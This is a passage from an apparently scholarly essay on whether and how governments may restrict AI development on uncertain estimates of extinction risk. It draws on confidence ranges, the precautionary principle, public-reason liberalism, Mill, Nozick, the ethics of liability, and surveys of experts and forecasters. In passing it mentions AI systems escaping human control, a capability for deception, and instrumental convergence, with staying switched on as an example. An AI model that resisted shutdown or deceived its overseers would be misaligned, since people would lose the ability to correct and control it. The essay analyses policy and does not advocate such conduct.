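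Suppose officials are fairly confident that the risk from AI is between 1% and 3%, but very confident only that it is between 0.01% and 12%. The narrower range would justify the halt. If the stakes require the wider range, the officials can't rely on the narrower one, and their decision should depend on the rule they combine with Hill's maxim. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), Hill discusses a worst-case rule, which would favour the halt, and a unanimity rule, which would leave the question open.

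The maxim applies to doing nothing on weak evidence as well as to coercing people, because the stakes of inaction are also very high if extinction is possible. If officials may not rely on a poorly supported estimate of 3%, they also may not rely on a poorly supported estimate of 0.01%.

The more useful part of Hill's proposal is that experts say how confident they are in each range, and policymakers decide how much confidence a decision requires. An expert who reports only one range has to choose its width, and her own caution can affect that choice without anyone noticing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports probability and confidence separately. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) gives the example of the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause. The IPCC has high confidence that this warming is likely to be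 between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

### Three kinds of confidence

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) split confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate might change with new information. They illustrate these distinctions with two American decisions about the use of force.

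In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a site in Syria called al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme. Analysts were virtually certain that it was a military facility, but they could not find the other parts of such a programme, so Hayden gave the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, which left time to learn more. (Israel destroyed it later that year.)

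The analysts were less certain about Abbottabad and disagreed more. But by the spring of 2011, officials had run out of practical ways to learn who lived there, and every delay gave the occupants another chance to leave. Obama ordered the raid. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the main change since the previous autumn was that officials had little prospect of learning more.

In one experiment, 223 national security professionals judged a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The experiment varied the probability and three kinds of confidence, and each kind affected the answers. This shows that officials can distinguish the three kinds, but not that they weigh them correctly.

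The evidence on extinction from AI is thin and opinions vary widely. These facts are often given as reasons to wait, which helps only if new information is likely to change the estimates. In the debate that Karger and colleagues organised, four months of argument hardly changed either side's estimates. If tests of new models would not change them either, low confidence is no reason to delay a halt, though it may still be a reason not to impose one. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that in standard decision theory the reliability of evidence does not directly affect the choice, but that many people think a government should not harm anyone without concrete justification.

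### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks that asking experts for a probability is part of the problem. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might say the probability of a star is 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you are sure of only one star in six, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, and he calls this 4/6 the Plausibility of a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance of the three unseen sides.

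An expert can describe a risk by dividing 100% into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the evidence for it divided by the total evidence for and against. An estimate of 25% could therefore mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is the evidence for it plus the ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

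Lohn applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how much they think they don't know. He suspects their Beliefs did differ, but nobody asked the questions needed to find out.

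The method still requires judgment. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula for combining them. Lohn acknowledges that the formulas can give strange and varied results and that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable".

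The method also doesn't settle when to act. A government that acts on Belief will seldom restrict a new technology, and one that acts on Plausibility will restrict almost any technology that people know little about, so officials still have to choose between the lowest and highest values. But the method does give them two more questions to ask each expert: how strong is the evidence that the harm will occur, and how strong is the evidence that it will not? A state has a much better case for closing a laboratory if its 25% estimate comes from evidence of danger than if it comes mostly from ignorance.

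### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle says that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use a version of it to argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They write that experts disagree about the probability but generally agree that it is not zero. Even if that obligation exists, the weak principle only rules out uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, and a state could satisfy it with a disclosure duty.

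Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, the state should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents show that it is safe. No developer could show that all its future systems will stay under control, so the principle would justify halting development. But it would also forbid the halt if halting might cause serious harm. Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strong principle therefore rules out every option, including doing nothing.

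Sunstein defends a narrower principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under it, when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a reliable probability, a government should take special care to prevent it, while counting the costs of its precautions and any new risks they create. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds that precautions must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means that a state prefers the consistent precautions that do less harm.

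Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor using a related rule, maximin, under which a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson argues that maximin suits AI because the probabilities are uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He adds that the estimates are not arbitrary, since people can estimate each step towards extinction from past cases and multiply the results. But multiplying compounds the disagreement, so if plausible values for each of three steps differ tenfold, their products can differ a thousandfold.

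Taken literally, maximin does not support the illustrative halt, because the halt removes only 1% of the risk and the worst outcome is extinction with or without it. Maximin supports the halt only if it is applied to expected losses at the highest probability estimate. At 12%, the expected loss is $960 trillion without the halt and about $951 trillion with it, including the halt's cost.

### Precaution against the precaution

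That comparison assumes that the halt would not raise the risk. Suppose the government cannot rule out that the halt would raise it by 1% of its present level, from 12% to 12.12%. The worst expected loss with the halt is then about $970 trillion, and the halt is no longer justified under the same rule. To be justified, it would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.05% of its present level, even on the most pessimistic estimate of its effects.

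Supporters of a halt can answer that a government can lift it, whereas nobody can undo extinction. This is a good answer to complaints about lost profits or delayed products. It does not help if the halt itself leads to an equally permanent catastrophe, for example because a rival with worse safeguards builds the dangerous system first.

They can also say that these backfire scenarios are speculative. Some are, but under Steel's consistency requirement, whether the state accepts a plausible chain of events or demands firmer evidence, it must apply the same standard to extinction from AI and to a halt that backfires. The warnings that Tokson cites do not settle this, because they concern how dangerous AI is, and an expert on machine learning has no special knowledge of whether a ban in one country would move the work to another.

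A more promising reply is to choose precautions that are less likely to backfire. Tokson's example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, which is far from a halt. Even disclosure has dangers, since publishing a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them, but a confidential report to a regulator avoids much of that risk. Such light measures hardly need maximin to justify them, because their benefits can outweigh their burdens even at the lowest estimate in the range. A halt does need maximin or another rule that favours high estimates, and such a rule can justify a halt only if the government has good evidence about what developers elsewhere would do.

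## Whether people can be coerced on beliefs they reasonably reject

A government that has settled on a probability, and on a rule for acting on it, still has to answer the developer it wants to stop, who may think the probability absurd. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a liberal state has no good answer. Their argument has three premises:

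1. The state may not coerce people on grounds that reasonable people can reject.
2. The case for restricting AI development depends on high estimates of the chance of catastrophe.
3. Reasonable people can reject those estimates.

The conclusion is that the estimates cannot justify restrictions on AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the first premise by comparing policy forecasts to betting odds. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because people can ignore them. Nobody can opt out of a law, so a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the public, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster. They think this matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly, as with limits on open AI models.

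Political philosophers call this requirement public justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a law meets it when members of the public have sufficient reason to endorse the law. Not everyone has to actually agree, because only reasonable objections count. The encyclopedia's *Public Reason* describes disagreement as reasonable when it comes from the normal working of human reason under fairly good conditions, rather than from prejudice or self-interest.

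The disagreement about AI seems to be reasonable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Mitchell knows the subject well, but so does the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google partly so he could speak freely about the danger. If reasonable people can reject Hinton's view, they can also reject Mitchell's.

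The argument therefore needs a rule about who loses when neither side can convince the other. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on those who would limit freedom. They add in a note that advocates of restrictions must also answer concerns that their estimates are biased upwards, and that anyone who used low estimates to justify restrictions should face the same scrutiny.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule the Fundamental Liberal Principle and quotes John Stuart Mill, who placed the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty". But some liberties may deserve more protection than others. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), writing about public health, deny that every choice carries a presumption against state interference, so they see no reason why the most modest measures should need a weighty justification. By the same reasoning, a developer required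 to file a report has a weaker objection than one ordered to stop work.

### When science is controversial

The argument goes back to the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how citizens with different religions and philosophies could justify laws to one another. He thought they should appeal to reasons they can share. For factual claims, these include common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial".

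Estimates of extinction risk from AI are controversial. But Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016) point out in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* that Rawls never explained how much disagreement makes a scientific conclusion controversial. If a few sincere and informed dissenters are enough, Rawls's test may also rule out laws based on climate science, which Kappel discusses in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021). Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, warns that a strict reading would have left governments with no effective response to COVID-19, because experts disagreed and most citizens could not check the research. A loose reading allows almost any factual claim, and Reid thinks existing theories struggle to avoid both results.

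Badano and Bonotti argue in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* that scientists can give public reasons for a conclusion even when they disagree about it, provided that citizens share the standards for judging those reasons and agree that the standards apply to the subject. Philosophical proofs of God's existence fail this test because many people who accept conceptual analysis elsewhere deny that it can support any claim about the supernatural.

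Forecasts of extinction from AI fail the test in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trained forecasters can predict geopolitical events, but deny that anyone has shown this skill extends to extinction. An experiment showing that a model can break into a computer network passes the test, because hardly anyone denies that experiments can reveal what a model does. The legitimacy argument is therefore strong against bare estimates but much weaker against experimental evidence of danger, even when experts disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

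Rawls also limited his requirement to fundamental political questions in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). A permanent ban on a field of research might raise such a question, but a duty to test a product before selling it looks more like ordinary regulation.

### Expertise and the right to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone has the right to decide because she knows what should be done. A doctor may know best, but her permission to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. Estlund asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if the pope knows God's will, Estlund thinks, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist's objection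 can count even if atheism is false.

Estlund had used this argument against the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more say in politics. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund wrote that reasonable citizens could suspect highly educated people of sharing some undetected bias. He thought it was enough that reasonable people could hold this suspicion, so he did not say whether it was true. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar suspicion about AI researchers, many of whom entered the field because they believed AI would change the world.

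Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", provided it is accurate. That condition is hard to meet with AI, since nobody can check which experts know best. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which no expertise is robust enough.

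Estlund still thinks a government may act when citizens disagree. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly conducted trial binds the jailer even if the verdict is wrong, because the procedure tends to reach correct verdicts. Similarly, a citizen who rightly thinks a tax unjust may still have a duty to pay it if the legislature heard and answered the objections, though Estlund accepts that this duty has limits. A legislature that hears from both Hinton and Mitchell and then votes for a halt has not committed the fallacy, because the experts only advised it. An official who orders a halt just because a panel of experts named a high number comes much closer to committing it. Estlund's argument therefore limits who may decide on a halt but does not rule one out.

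### The people who bear the risk

Developers may be exposing other people to a risk of death that those people have not accepted. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people might agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the same freedom in return. Driving is an example. Advanced AI does not fit this bargain, because a handful of companies impose the risk and almost none of the people who bear it will train a model. Many of them may gain better medicines or software, but nobody asked them whether they would accept the risk in exchange.

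A sceptic can answer that this argument assumes what is in dispute. If the risk is negligible, developers are not imposing anything that needs consent. This is a fair reply to someone who treats the risk as established, but acting on the sceptic's belief also affects people who reasonably reject it. If officials treat the risk as negligible, a woman who reasonably believes it is 10% has to live with it.

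Leaving developers free also involves coercion. If someone enters a data centre to switch it off, the police will arrest them. Lister (2011) notes in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* that the state backs property with the threat of force. When the state protects a data centre, it enforces a policy that some reasonable people reject, so a principle that forbids such policies cannot automatically favour the developer.

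To break the tie, the principle needs a default. Lister, a political theorist, distinguishes two versions. In one, a coercive law must be acceptable to every reasonable person, or there should be no law on the matter. In the other, only the reasons for a law must be acceptable, so officials set aside any unacceptable reasons and decide based on the rest. A review of Lister's later book, *Public Reason and Political Community*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the second version lets the state coerce someone who thinks that even the shared reasons count against the law.

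The first version would let a single reasonable sceptic veto a halt. Lister's main worry about it is that it would also let libertarians veto much redistributive taxation. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording concerns the beliefs behind a restriction, so it fits the second version better. That version gives them less than they want, because officials would have to ignore the 10% estimate but could still impose a halt if evidence from experiments and accidents justified one.

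### Sharing a reason without sharing a number

The premise that restrictions depend on high estimates is the easiest to deny. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, imagined that a spaceship of giant aliens had landed. Nobody would have the data to estimate the chance of doom, but people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population until it understood them better. Citizens could agree on that precaution without agreeing on a probability. However, the comparison favors the case for restricting AI, because everyone could see the spaceship, while people still dispute whether anything so powerful and alien is coming.

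Citizens can also agree that a law is better than no law without agreeing that it is the best one. Lister describes an example from the philosopher Gerald Gaus in which four people rank proposals A, B, C and D differently, but all prefer both A and B to having no law. Two think C is worse than no law, and one thinks the same of D. Gaus concludes that a reasonable procedure, such as a vote, may choose between A and B.

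The same test distinguishes between the measures in the previous section. People at both ends of that section's range of estimates, 0.01% and 12%, can accept the disclosure duty, but those at the low end think the illustrative halt is worse than no measure. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject both measures as protection against that risk, but might still accept disclosure as protection against computer crime.

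Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Another reader of their newsletter asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. Disclosure would help, but it might prevent only a tiny part of the harm. If the risk is 12%, a state that adopts only what every reasonable sceptic can accept may do far too little.

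The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* takes a more flexible position. It calls for a stronger justification when a measure responds to anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government processes. It names transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who are more worried about AI than its two authors are. It also calls US export controls on AI chips a modest intervention, and says that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. Under the argument in the two authors' earlier essay, such disagreement would count against the controls. More plausibly, disagreement raises the standard a measure must meet, and raises it further for more burdensome measures.

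Their point about responsibility has more force against restrictions meant to prevent misuse than against those meant to prevent loss of control. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, most of the blame lies with the criminal, but a developer cannot blame anyone else if it loses control of its own model.

### Mill on bridges and poisons

A restriction may also wrong the person it restrains, particularly if he would have harmed nobody. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that officials know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, Mill thinks the officer should warn him and let him decide.

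This rule protects people who risk only themselves. It does not cover a developer whose system might kill others, because Mill held that society may restrain conduct that harms other people. But he did not think that a risk to others always justifies interference. He feared that governments would be more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, because they could fairly describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier.

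Mill's example is the sale of poisons. If people bought them only to commit murder, the state could ban them, but poisons also have useful purposes. Mill would let the state require warning labels and make sellers record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would always make poisons more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

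Compulsory disclosure resembles Mill's labels and registers, while licensing is closer to his certificate. A developer who turns out to have been harmless loses little by keeping records, but he may lose his business if he cannot get a licence. The comparison is limited because a register deters poisoners by helping the police catch them afterwards, and nobody would be left to catch a developer who caused human extinction.

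Mill accepted heavier restrictions on people who had proved dangerous. He would allow a penalty for getting drunk if the drinker had a previous conviction for drunken violence, but would leave other drinkers alone. On that reasoning, the state may single out a developer who has concealed a serious safety failure, but has less reason to single out one who has merely worked in a field that experts fear.

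### Nozick on risk and compensation

Nozick asks how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. He sees no principled way for a natural-rights theory to set a threshold of expected harm above which an act violates a person's rights, because such theories hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. He is left with three options: the state can prohibit a risky act, permit it if the actor compensates the people he actually harms, or permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk.

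Compensation after extinction is impossible, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Developers could in principle pay in advance, as with the fee on training runs that Trout proposes. But at $1 million a life, a 1% chance of killing everyone would cost the developer $10,000 a person, or $80 trillion in all. No company could pay that, and many people would refuse the money. Prohibition is therefore the only one of Nozick's options left for a risk that large.

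A prohibition can restrict someone who would have done no harm. Nozick's example is a man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive, though he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. Nobody can identify the harmless drivers beforehand, but Nozick asks why such a man should bear the full burden of that uncertainty. He considers the claim that those who gain safety from the ban should compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis.

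Nozick thinks this claim is too broad. You owe nothing to a man whom you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. People who live near a factory also owe its owner nothing for stopping him from using an efficient but very risky process, even if the process would have turned out to be harmless. The case for compensation is strongest when a ban seriously disadvantages someone by taking away an activity that people generally do and that plays an important part in their lives.

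A company that the state forbids to train a frontier model is much like the factory owner. It loses profits from an unusual and possibly dangerous activity, and by Nozick's reasoning nobody has to compensate it. An engineer whom the state bars from all software work is closer to the driver, because she loses her ordinary means of earning a living. The same is true of a small firm that did nothing risky but had built its product on a model that the state withdrew.

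Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's wider project fails at every step. The idea that people who gain from a precaution should share its cost can still be right even if that project fails. It also gives officials more reason to check an estimate, because acting on it would reduce their own budget. But full compensation would reward companies for starting hazardous projects in the hope of being paid to stop.

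### Harmless in fact or on the evidence

Whether a halt wrongs a harmless developer depends partly on a dispute in the ethics of self-defence. Philosophers call someone liable to defensive force if using it against him would not wrong him. On a fact-relative view, his liability depends on the threat he actually poses, while on an evidence-relative view it depends on what the evidence available at the time supports.

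Both views face difficult cases. If a robber points an unloaded gun at a shopkeeper and she injures him, believing that she must to save her life, few people would say that she wronged him, even though he could not have shot her. This counts against the fact-relative view. If a customer reaches for his phone and, by bad luck, all the evidence suggests that he is drawing a gun, the shopkeeper may be blameless for injuring him, but it is hard to believe that he has no complaint. This counts against the evidence-relative view.

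The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly swerves towards a pedestrian. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that the driver is liable, because she chose an activity she knew carried a small risk and now poses a real threat. Jonathan Quong holds that she is not liable, because her decision to drive respected the pedestrian's rights, given the evidence she had.

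On the fact-relative view, halting a developer whose system would have been safe wrongs him, even if the officials made no mistake. On the evidence-relative view, it does not wrong him if the evidence showed that he was imposing a serious and unjustified risk. An expert's credence of 10% does not show this by itself. If it did, people could make a man liable to force just by being afraid of him. A developer who hides alarming test results resembles the robber because he has helped create the appearance of danger, while one who publishes his tests and answers his critics is more like the customer with the phone.

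A state could not easily base compensation on whether a halted system would have been safe, because if the halt succeeds, nobody may ever find out. A court could still examine what the evidence showed when officials gave the order. This is a reason to record that evidence at the time, whichever view of liability is correct.

The halt may be justified even if the developer is not liable. Firefighters may demolish an innocent person's house to stop a fire from destroying a town. The owner has done nothing to lose his rights, but the town's safety outweighs them. It would still be unfair to leave him with the whole loss. Likewise, a state can be right to halt a blameless developer to prevent a much greater harm and still owe the developer some compensation.

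### Where a company's claims are weaker

Mill called trade "a social act" and thought that limits on production do not violate the principle of individual liberty and are wrong only when they fail to achieve their purpose. He thought that a restriction that makes a product hard to obtain infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. On this view, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers had a stronger complaint about their liberty than the company did.

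A company's shareholders can hardly insist that the state resolve every doubt in their favour. The company cannot go to prison, and the shareholders chose to take a commercial risk. They can spread their money across many firms, and they normally lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does. They keep the profits if a dangerous project succeeds, while other people bear most of the loss if it ends in catastrophe.

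The company's employees have stronger claims. The US government once opened a criminal investigation under an arms export law into a programmer who had released encryption software, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An order that threatens an engineer with prison for publishing her work needs much stronger evidence than one that delays her employer's product, even if officials cite the same estimate for both.

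## Expert agreement as the required standard

The state should not issue an order that could send an engineer to prison on the basis of one expert's credence alone. An obvious further requirement is that other experts agree. This would be an epistemic standard, a rule about the kind and strength of support a credence needs before the state may act on it.

Agreement can be evidence because experts who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that a technology is dangerous, and each expert is twice as likely to issue a warning if it is dangerous as if it is safe. One warning raises the officials' estimate to about 2%. Warnings from five experts who investigated separately raise it to 24%. But if four of the five only repeat what the first told them, the estimate should stay at 2%.

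In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that agreement among experts adds no support if they all simply repeat one source. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, a newcomer learns no more from the followers than from the guru alone. Goldman did not require complete independence. A scientist who first heard a claim from a colleague still adds support if she would probably have rejected it had it been false. He thought a lay person could also look at how well rival experts answer each other's arguments, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best guide of all, but nobody has one for predicting extinctions.

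AI models are an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. But the models were trained on overlapping texts, probably including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A government that treated their answers as 241 independent estimates would mostly be counting the same human opinions again.

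*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), by the University of Michigan philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, proposes a test lay people can use to decide which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree. They first ask whether a scientist does research in the relevant field, whether she is honest (about conflicts of interest, for instance), and whether she shares her data, submits to peer review and responds to criticism. By Anderson's criteria, someone who keeps repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation is not trustworthy. They then check whether the trustworthy scientists agree. Anderson applied the test to global warming and argued that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could carry it out.

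The relevant field is harder to identify for AI. A researcher who trains models knows how they behave today. Whether a future model could kill everyone also depends on biology, military security and how governments would respond, and few people know much about all of these.

### What the experts would have to agree on

Experts can agree on how likely a harm is, agree only that the risk is too large to ignore, or agree on what to do about it. Advocates often treat one kind of agreement as if it were another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a "broad consensus" that AI with goals its makers did not intend poses a significant threat, and argues for a coordinated international halt. Its evidence includes a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global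 priority, but that statement included no probability or remedy. It also cites a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while the other 62% put the chance below 10%.

Experts agree more readily on vaguer claims. In the study that Lohn used to illustrate Belief and Plausibility, a worried group put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. When the question covered the next thousand years and any severe harm to humanity, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the same groups gave 40% and 30%. A minister could truthfully say that the groups nearly agreed or that they differed by a factor of 250, depending on which question the minister cited.

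### The surveys and the tournament

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, inviting people who have published at leading AI conferences. It received 738 responses in 2022, a response rate of about 17%, and 2,778 in 2023, about 15%. One question in 2023 asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to Kauk, 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

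These figures cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but lose control. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by a human failure to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. An outcome cannot be more likely to result from one cause than from all causes combined, so the added detail in the question probably made the outcome seem more likely.

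The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get more careful answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, moved into mixed teams, and then read another team's arguments. FRI paid prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

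The 3% and 0.38% used earlier are the AI experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar, in an account written with FRI, reports medians of 12% and 2.13% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The medians don't show most of the disagreement. Some participants put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, and the superforecasters' nonzero estimates spanned about eleven orders of magnitude. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

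Even the most active participants seldom changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. The format may also have contributed. One participant commented on the announcement that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details.

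Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. In the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score, the median estimate for extinction was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This only weakly supports the lower figures, because only five AI experts were in that top fifth and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found that superforecasters had also underestimated short-term AI progress by more than the experts had.

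The two groups agreed much more on priorities. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the main threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. So experts can agree on a response even when their probability estimates differ tenfold, at least when the response involves spending money and not coercion.

### Newer panels

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Respondents showed little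 agreement on when anyone should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists.

Field also found that 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers.

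Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Their average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations took no additional precautions. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%, or 12% with "pragmatic" precautions.

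These percentages look much higher than the tournament's, but "catastrophe" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. The figures are also means, which a few high answers can pull up, and the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues conclude from the findings that urgent action is needed, including regulation and liability, but acknowledge that they did not ask the panel which precautions would work.

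*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest results, from a May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert puts the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Part of the dispute about danger is therefore about how fast AI will progress, which people can observe over time. Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller harms, with medians of 62% and 70% respectively for an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A government that required agreement before acting would already have it for rules against accidents on that scale.

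### Who answers, and who stays away

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer questions about them. Of the 826 people whose survey invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% completed the survey, and they warn that experts who volunteer may be more concerned than those who do not. Readers of FRI's announcement quoted similar evidence from the tournament's full report. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement long concerned with preventing extinction from AI. The report also found that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

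The effect can be large. At a February 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees shared their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and the median was 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. That was about three times the mean among researchers in that survey, though the organisers had also changed the question's wording.

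Other selection effects lower the estimates. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and so never publish at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its survey respondents. The salaries and shares of researchers at AI companies depend on continued development. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that closed within about two years, a period over which predicting little change is usually correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This optimism could raise or lower the estimates, since a person who expects AI to become very powerful may expect both greater benefits and greater dangers.

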